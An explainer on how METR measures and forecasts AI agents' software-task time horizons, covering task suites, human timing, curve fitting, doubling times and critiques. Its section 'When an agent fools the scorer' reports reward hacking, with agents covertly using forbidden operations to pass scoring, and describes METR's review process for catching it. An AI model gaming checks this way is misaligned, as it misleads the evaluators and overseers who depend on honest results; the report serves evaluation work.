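# How fast AI agents are improving at software tasks: how to measure it, forecast it and read release news

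## What is being measured, and the basic terms

AI agents for software are language models that use tools, such as a code editor and a command line, to write, run and correct programs over many steps with little or no human help. Researchers track their progress mainly by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured as the working time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the best public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks of roughly an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best at up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

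Both figures come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Product launches and press reports tend to give other numbers, such as how many hours an agent ran or how much code a company's agents wrote, and those can rise for different reasons.

### Agents, scaffolds and tasks

A language model by itself only reads and produces text. To work on a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is software that supplies the model with tools and instructions. The scaffold passes the task to the model, and the model outputs a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce the next command. This loop continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

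An agent is the model and the scaffold together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, uses the word in this sense. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold, so METR tries scaffolds on a small practice set before the real test. The scaffolds it tries include the commercial products Claude Code and Codex, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

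For testing purposes, a software task is a self-contained piece of work with written instructions and a result that a computer can check. A short task in Kwa and colleagues' collection, which takes a person about nine minutes, is to find and fix a mistake in the input files for a simulation of moving molecules. A longer one, which takes a person about eight hours, is to speed up a Python program that tests financial trades on past data. The agent has to write custom code for graphics chips, with a target of making the program thirty times faster. The program must still do everything it did before.

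The steps of the long task depend on each other, so it differs from a series of separate nine-minute tasks. Someone speeding up a program changes a part, measures the result, discovers that the change broke something or moved the bottleneck, and uses what they learned to try again. METR requires this kind of dependence for a task to count as long. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

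### Capability, adoption and output

News about coding agents conflates three quantities. Capability is what agents can do when someone gives them a task. Adoption is how many people and firms use them, how often, and for how much of their work. Output is the finished software that results.

A single article can report both capability and use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and that top researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. The 46% is only a loose measure of capability, because it depends on which tasks people choose to give the agents. If researchers give a better model harder work, the percentage can stay the same while the agents improve. The $23,000 measures use, and would double if the same researchers ran the same model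 on twice as many jobs.

Another OpenAI figure mostly measures adoption, though it sounds like a measure of capability. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day of work its human researchers do. That ratio can rise because agents manage longer tasks or because people give them more tasks.

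Capability, adoption and output need not grow at the same speed. Capability jumps when a company releases a new model or somebody builds a better scaffold. Adoption depends on price, habit, an employer's permission and the supply of computing power, and it can keep rising for years without a new model. Output depends on the slowest step. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the time needed to get a program to its users, and deciding what to build, reviewing and testing take the rest. Even if agents cut the coding time to zero, the program would still take 60% as long as before, so faster coding alone can make the team ship at most about 1.7 times as fast.

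OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but cautioned that the overall pace of progress would probably not rise as much as those counts, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. A November post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), lists lines of code changed among the company's "outputs". Lines of code are better treated as activity, because a program can double in length without doing anything more for its users.

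### The time horizon

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the human time of the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate (50% unless another is given). Human time is how long a task takes a skilled person, and METR measures it mostly by timing paid professionals. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the measure, reported that the models of the time completed almost every task that took people under four minutes and fewer than one in ten of those that took over about four hours. Their 50% time horizons fell between those two lengths.

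AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the 2025 paper, starts with a typical result, METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. This means METR predicts that the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task from METR's collection that would take a skilled person that long.

A horizon measures the difficulty of a task in units of human effort. The most common mistake is to read it as the time the agent spends working. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps, often writing a piece of code in one go and having less to look up. A long working time also doesn't imply a long horizon. A company may truthfully announce that its agent worked for thirty hours without stopping, but the agent may have spent that time on a task a competent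 programmer would finish in a morning.

An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can do half of every two-hour job, or any two-hour job half the time. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded on every attempt at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wants dependable work therefore needs a stricter standard. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons at 80% success, which were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

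The larger gap is between test tasks and jobs. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee who knows the code may need far less time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and standards of success that no program can check. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

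### Doubling time and the logarithmic scale

The doubling time is the period in which the time horizon of the best models doubles. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues now put it at about 3.6 months. To turn a doubling time of *d* months into growth per year, divide 12 by *d* to get the number of doublings, then raise 2 to that power:

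growth per year = 2^(12/*d*)

With *d* = 7 months, there are 1.71 doublings in a year, so growth over the year is a factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3. With *d* = 3.6 months, there are 3.33 doublings, and the factor is 2^3.33, or about 10.

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time for a 1-hour horizon to reach 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 11 times | 21 months |
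| 4 months | 3 | 8 times | 64 times | 12 months |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 102 times | 11 months |

Small differences in the doubling time matter because halving it squares the yearly growth factor. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, but the 2025 paper's headline figure was seven. A reader who accepted the four-month figure would think the original trend was eightfold growth a year, and would miss most of the acceleration since.

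Growth of this sort is hard to show on an ordinary chart. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long. If o3's point were a metre above the baseline, GPT-2's would be a third of a millimetre above it, and every model before about 2023 would look like zero. METR's charts therefore often use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. The distance from one second to ten seconds is the same as the distance from one hour to ten hours. On this scale, steady doubling appears as a straight line, a steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means the pace has changed.

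The scale also shows why forecasters care more about the slope than about any single point. If every horizon METR has measured were ten times too long, the error would equal 3.3 doublings. That would move the date of any milestone by just under two years if horizons double every seven months, or by one year if they double every 3.6 months.

But equal steps on the axis need not be equally hard for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the line's steep sections may therefore partly reflect how task length relates to difficulty.

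### How METR's chart became the standard

METR published the measure in March 2025 to get around a problem with ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a score. A benchmark stops being useful once it is saturated, meaning that the best models pass nearly everything. Researchers then replace it with a harder one, whose scores they cannot compare with the old ones. No single benchmark could rank both GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. Forecasting was even harder because, as the essay *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* observes, nobody can predict future models' scores on tests that do not exist yet.

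Measuring tasks by how long they take people gave all the tests a common unit. Richard Ngo had earlier proposed describing AI systems by the length of time over which they could match a person, and Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra had discussed similar ideas. Kwa and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. They assembled 170 tasks, from one-second choices to projects of many hours, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same tasks and plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

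The graph reached far more people than the paper. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critical article, concedes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have reposted it endlessly, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's first introduction to the case that AI matters. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task suite, the fixed collection of tasks it tests models on. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete, and by May METR's results page warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

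### Who relies on the answer

Many developers of frontier models, those among the most capable at release, have committed to choosing safety measures based on measured capabilities, so they need to know what their models can do. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute, so its measurements reach governments.

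One risk that particularly concerns all of them is that agents will become good enough at software to speed up the making of better agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence on how far this had already happened at one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders depend even more on public measures.

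Forecasters use the trend to predict when AI will gain particular abilities. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, based her January predictions for the year on METR's results, but by March she judged them much too conservative. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts should instead be lowered, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents far behind the extrapolated trend on real work.

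The companies are also now discussing whether to use a measurement to set the pace of development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He would base the limits largely on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code, among other things. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different time horizons.

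## Choosing tasks and timing people on them

To calculate a model's horizon, METR needs a set of tasks and a human time for each one. It has to decide what kinds of work to cover, write tasks that a program can score, pay people to do them, and turn the results into a single length per task. In a March 2026 analysis, METR tried many ways of calculating horizons from this data and judged that the choice of tasks caused more uncertainty than any of the statistical choices.

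### What work the tasks stand for

Nobody has a list of all the world's software work to draw a fair sample from, so Kwa and colleagues tried to cover the skills that people use in software engineering and research. Many benchmark makers keep only problems that current models get wrong, which makes the models look weaker compared with people than they are. METR mostly wanted realistic tasks that someone with a few years' experience could do, whether or not they were hard for models.

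The suite combines three collections:

| Collection | Kind of task | Human time | Tasks in the first version (March 2025) | Tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | Single steps in a programmer's work | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | Self-contained jobs in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
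| RE-Bench | Open-ended research engineering in machine learning | 8 hours each | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | | 170 | 228 |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure models as weak as GPT-2 and GPT-3. In one, the model picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. In another, it decides which team at a company should investigate an alert. METR wrote 71 tasks without looking at how models did on them, then dropped five that more than one person had failed.

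The shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, such as looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. Kwa and colleagues think a task has to take about an hour before it could be a commercially useful project by itself. A ten-minute task is more like the easiest meaningful step of a project, such as configuring a common software package.

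The suite had very few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay about the first version, counts only six between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests in which the player must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. It argues that a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. Even without such training, solving one more of the six tasks raises the success rate in that range by 17 percentage points.

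### Writing tasks that a program can score

An HCAST task consists of written instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a scoring program. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. Anything else the task requires must be in the starting materials or on the internet, because neither people nor agents can ask a colleague. METR has somebody complete each task at least once before using it, to make sure it is possible.

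The scoring program gives a score from 0 to 1. Many tasks allow only 0 or 1. For the others, METR sets a pass mark, which is also the target it gives people. RE-Bench tasks have no natural finishing point. For example, someone told to make a program run as fast as possible can always try to make it faster. METR therefore gave people eight hours to get the best result they could, and set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. It counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long.

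Automatic scoring excludes work that depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a design is sensible. Very few of the tasks penalise a single mistake heavily, partly because human times for such tasks would have been more expensive to collect. Agents do worse on messier work, so these omissions probably make them look more capable than they are.

METR keeps most of its tasks secret to stop developers from training models on them, deliberately or by accident. METR says 34 of the 228 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all the difference comes from RE-Bench, where the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is strong in general at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench. METR therefore suspects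 the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

### When an agent fools the scorer

An agent can sometimes pass the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. One RE-Bench task is to build a text-prediction model without using certain operations, including division. Kwa and colleagues found that agents sometimes used forbidden operations indirectly, in ways that no automatic check could detect. They concluded that cheating did not meaningfully affect their results, but the models they tested dated from 2025 or earlier.

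According to METR, its current procedure starts with six separate runs of the agent on each task. Language models and keyword searches then flag runs that look like hacks, and METR's staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide which scores to change, so a pass that an agent got by cheating can become a failure. They also check whether the agent had enough tokens to finish. The runs should in theory take about a day, but with repairs and reviews a measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks.

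Any hack that goes unflagged still counts as a success. METR can reduce that risk by fixing the tasks themselves. For Time Horizon 1.1, it altered or removed tasks that were easy to hack, had confusing instructions or had errors in their scoring programs. Scoring errors can also count a correct solution as a failure.

### Paying people to do the tasks

METR calls the people it times baseliners. For HCAST and RE-Bench, they are contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' relevant experience. Most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. They work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to check for cheating. Kwa and colleagues discarded attempts in which a baseliner had used prohibited AI tools. RE-Bench allowed AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark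 for models.

Baseliners earn a bonus for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. For SWAA, METR timed its own employees on a special web page, because its usual set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much to time a two-second task accurately.

Baseliners who are new to the code can take much longer than its maintainers, the people who look after it. When Kwa and colleagues tried five real problems from one of METR's own software projects, contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as maintainers. A maintainer fixed one problem in 5 minutes, while a contractor needed 81. Another problem took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before the project could accept it.

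The researchers also gave these problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. Five problems are too few to be conclusive, but the results support METR's comparison of baseliners to new hires or freelancers. Multiplying a model's horizon by an experienced employee's hourly pay will therefore overestimate the value of the work.

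Baseliners spend some of their time on things other than solving the problem. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and reported that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a network connection. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a ten-minute task may contain only a few minutes of programming. This may partly explain why Fithian found that thirty-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute ones.

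### From several attempts to one length

Fithian reports that METR typically collected about four human attempts per task. To combine the successful ones, METR uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the times together and takes the root that matches their number:

task length = (*t*₁ × *t*₂ × … × *t*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose three people finish a task in 1 hour, 2 hours and 4 hours. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2, so METR would list the task at two hours. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes. If the slowest person had taken 8 hours instead of 4, the ordinary average would rise to 3 hours 40 minutes, but the geometric mean would rise only to about 2 hours 31 minutes.

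The geometric mean's resistance to slow outliers suits the data because people's times on a task tend to vary by ratios, so taking twice the typical time is about as common as taking half of it. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted models' success better than the ordinary average did.

The calculation excludes failed attempts. Of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for the first version, only 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures partly because many seemed to have causes that would not apply to a model, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of expertise in the field. The pay scheme added to the failures, because a contractor stuck on one task could often expect to earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving to another.

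But leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. If a fourth person in the example above had given up after six hours, METR would still list the task at two hours. Counting that attempt as a success at six hours would raise the length to about 2 hours 38 minutes, which would still be too low because the person had not finished. The problem is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

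*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners themselves and got about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers regard this figure as artificially low because of the pay scheme, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has overtaken professional programmers.

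When no baseliner succeeds at a task, or none attempts it, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. The estimate draws on evidence such as the lengths of similar tasks or the time someone took while testing whether the task worked. The first version relied on estimates for 21 of 169 tasks, or about 12%. Fithian puts the share in Time Horizon 1.1 at 29%.

### How wrong the lengths may be

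METR estimated how accurately a single attempt measures a task's length by comparing the times of different people who had succeeded at the same task. It assumed that each time was the task's true length multiplied by a random error. Under this assumption, 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of the true length, in either direction. Combining two successful attempts narrows the range to about a factor of 2, and combining four narrows it to about 1.6.

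METR checked its estimates on tasks where a researcher had recorded an estimate before any baseliner succeeded. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. So if METR estimates that a task takes 16 hours, its true length could plausibly be from 4 to 64 hours, and for about one task in five the error is larger than that.

METR's researchers have given opposite views on whether the listed lengths of the longest tasks are too short or too long. Kwa and colleagues thought they might be too short, since the calculation leaves out failed attempts. The later analysis suggests that most are too long. When lengths contain a lot of random error, the tasks at the top of the list are disproportionately those whose lengths happened to come out too high. The second argument looks stronger for Time Horizon 1.1, because most of its longest tasks have estimated lengths, which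 leaving out failed attempts does not directly affect. Lengths that are too long would exaggerate the horizons of the best models.

The human times may also be biased in a way that nobody outside METR can currently check. ErnestScribbler points out that if stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, the times for those tasks would be misleadingly short compared with the times for easy ones. That could change the doubling time as well as individual horizons. The other errors in human times that ErnestScribbler tried moved the doubling time by less than 10%. Testing for this bias would require knowing who did which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for that information.

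### Why long tasks are scarce

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and that METR must build new ones because AI is progressing rapidly. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR had already added 73 HCAST tasks that were not ready for the first version but had since passed its quality checks. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, changing the listed human time for 26 of those.

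The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, one fewer than in the first version, and used estimates for the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, gave this as one reason not to take the exact horizons of the newest models literally. METR had no rigid rule for choosing the added tasks, and thinks they probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The revision shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

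Measuring long tasks properly would take a great deal of skilled labour. Kwa and colleagues used 2,529 hours of human attempts, nearly all on HCAST and RE-Bench, where attempts averaged about four and a half hours. If METR wanted three successful times for a 30-hour task on which half of all attempts fail, it would need about six attempts. If the failures took as long as the successes, those attempts would take 180 hours, which is more than a month of full-time specialist work for one task. METR would also have to find people willing to spend most of a week on a problem they might not solve, under a scheme that paid for only eight hours.

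A long task is also harder to write. It needs a problem that is large enough but does not split into independent pieces, and a scoring program that accepts every good solution without leaving an easy way to cheat. Mistakes in the task also do more harm, because they can waste days of a baseliner's time.

### The tasks added in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues used both baselining and estimation to set the difficulty of the much longer tasks in the November update. With estimates, METR can include work that would be impractical to time repeatedly. But unless these estimates are better than its earlier ones, the lengths given for individual tasks could still easily be several times too long or too short.

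Some of the new tasks depend on judgement, which the original rules excluded by requiring automatic scoring. In one, according to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the results and found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised by models' weakness on open-ended tasks and welcomed the move towards more creative tests.

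Human scoring lets METR evaluate work that a program cannot grade, though someone has to assess each answer. If a researcher judges a proposed test useless, that shows the model failed, but not how many hours a person would have needed to design a good one.

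## Calculating a model's time horizon

METR runs a model on its suite and records the share of attempts that pass on each task. It then fits a smooth curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a skilled person needs for the task. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For the best models, few tasks lie near that point, so the shape METR assumes for the curve can change the result considerably.

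### The success curve

METR uses a logistic curve, which statisticians often fit to yes-or-no outcomes:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is a task's human time, *p* is the model's predicted chance of completing it, ln is the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718. The fit estimates *h* and *b* separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, *b*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

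The curve is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*b*

A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, close to METR's values for Claude Opus 4.6, has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by 0.66, so the model's chance on a 24-hour task is about 40%. Its chance is about 82% on a one-hour task and about 93% on a ten-minute task.

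An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Setting the right-hand side to 4 and solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*)

The model in the example has an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^1.67, or about 1.2 hours. If its slope were 1 instead of 0.6, with the same 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon would be 3 hours. For any other success rate *p*, (1/*p* − 1) replaces the 1/4.

METR finds *h* and *b* by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the pair that makes the model's actual record of passes and failures most probable. In symbols, it maximises the sum over all tasks of

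*w* × (*S* ln *p* + (1 − *S*) ln(1 − *p*))

where *S* is the share of attempts that passed and *w* is the task's weight. The weights are there because many tasks come in families. One family asks for crossword puzzles of different sizes, for example, and a model that can make one can probably make the others. METR gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, when it would otherwise count as much as 16. The suite has about 80 families, with between 1 and 20 tasks each. METR found that dropping the weights moves horizons by less than 10%.

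The method comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university exams. An exam board estimates each question's difficulty from how many students got it right, whereas METR sets a task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. Kwa and colleagues preferred this because a model's horizon then doesn't depend on which other models were tested, and because the result is in hours. The drawback is that the curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

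The researchers also tried giving partial credit for incomplete work, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about one hour to nearly two. They thought this overstated what recent models can do, because it is easier for a model to average half marks on a task than to match a person's performance in half its attempts.

### What the confidence interval covers

A different set of tasks would have produced a different horizon, and METR uses a bootstrap to estimate how different. Each round draws task families at random from the real suite, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and the model's attempts at each task, in the same way. A new curve is fitted to this sample to get its horizon. After 10,000 rounds, the confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

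METR's first suite gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, said in a January note for METR (2026) that readers should take such intervals literally. He had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The larger suite in METR's January update raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours. The interval was wide again for the next model, Opus 4.6. Cotra gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimate of about 12 hours.

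The upper limit for Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower limit is a little under half the estimate. The range is uneven because the suite has plenty of tasks of an hour or two to rule out a very short horizon, but few long tasks to rule out a very long one.

Errors in two models' horizons tend to go in the same direction, because a suite that happened to contain harder tasks would lower both. Comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. The intervals also don't account for mistakes in the human times or in the choice of curve, because the bootstrap keeps every task's human time fixed and fits the same kind of curve each time.

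### Higher success rates and the half-life model

The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two fitted parameters as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. If a model gets better only at very hard tasks, its curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the model hasn't become worse at any task. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve. METR kept the simple one partly because the 80% figure began as an afterthought, and partly because the suite has too few tasks to support more parameters.

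The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with only one parameter. Suppose that a task consists of many small steps, that failing any step fails the whole task, and that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human time. Success then decays like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

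*p* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon for every model. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the two curves give very different results at high success rates:

| Success rate required | METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 | Ord's constant failure rate |
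|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |

When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which was close enough to the predicted third given the noise in the data. Ord drew his curves over METR's and judged that they fit about as well overall, with one fewer parameter.

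*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits both kinds of curve to a set of mathematical programming problems. It notes that METR's version doesn't require a strict exponential decline, but needs an extra parameter for every model.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an essay replying to Ord, offers another explanation that fits about as well. It treats an attempt as a contest between the agent and the task, each with a rating like a chess player's. If the task's rating is its length *t* and the agent's rating is its time horizon *h*, the agent succeeds with probability *h* / (*h* + *t*), which is METR's curve with a slope of 1. On this account, longer tasks are harder, but not necessarily because they are longer chains of equally risky steps.

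Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) drops the assumption that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Another researcher had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter *k* for how that risk changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically around 0.6, and METR's human baseliners had about 0.37. With a *k* of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, compared with 32% under constant risk.

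That doesn't prove that an agent grows more reliable as it works. Ord pointed out in his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task were constant. Repeated attempts suggest that differences between tasks matter a lot. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

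Nobody knows which curve gives the right 99% horizon. Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as that of METR's curve, although the two fit the data about equally well. Kwa estimates that measuring the 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be allowed to be faulty, because if broken tasks limited every model to a 98% success rate, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

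Even the 80% figure is in dispute. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a statistical model in which tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. For one recent AI model, he estimated an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's estimate was 42 minutes. METR's statisticians agreed that random tasks are the right standard, but said that METR's method already comes close to it because it fits easy and hard tasks together. One of them had built a statistical model similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

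### Which level to quote

The 50% horizon is the best choice for comparing models because the data determine it most precisely. It can also help people decide what to delegate when bad results are quick to spot. Suppose a programmer gives an agent tasks that would each take the programmer 12 hours, and the agent completes half of them. The programmer spends an hour checking each result and redoes the failures from scratch. Each task then takes 7 hours of the programmer's time on average, instead of 12. If checking took 6 hours, the programmer would save no time.

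If attempts were independent, an agent with a 50% success rate would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. The actual chance is lower because an agent that has failed a task once will often fail it again.

The 80% horizon is a better guide for someone who wants most jobs completed, as long as they treat it as approximate. Neither figure is suitable for work where mistakes are serious and hard to detect. Kwa says that some of these tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, and for those a buyer has to test the agent on the job itself.

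### One model, many estimates

The analysis can substantially affect a horizon estimate. In February 2026 METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. The procedure had included regularization, a penalty on large parameter values meant to stop a curve from following noise too closely. Here the penalty grew with the square of the slope, which made every curve slightly too flat.

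Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's 50% horizon, and the model usually succeeds at them. A flatter curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the horizon. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the same flattening shortens it. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

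A few failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve gives a strong model an almost certain pass on very short tasks, and maximum likelihood penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A failure where the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure where it gave 50%. Fitting therefore flattens the curve to reduce the penalty, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one.

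METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6's was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, which had none over 30 hours to keep the fitted curve low.

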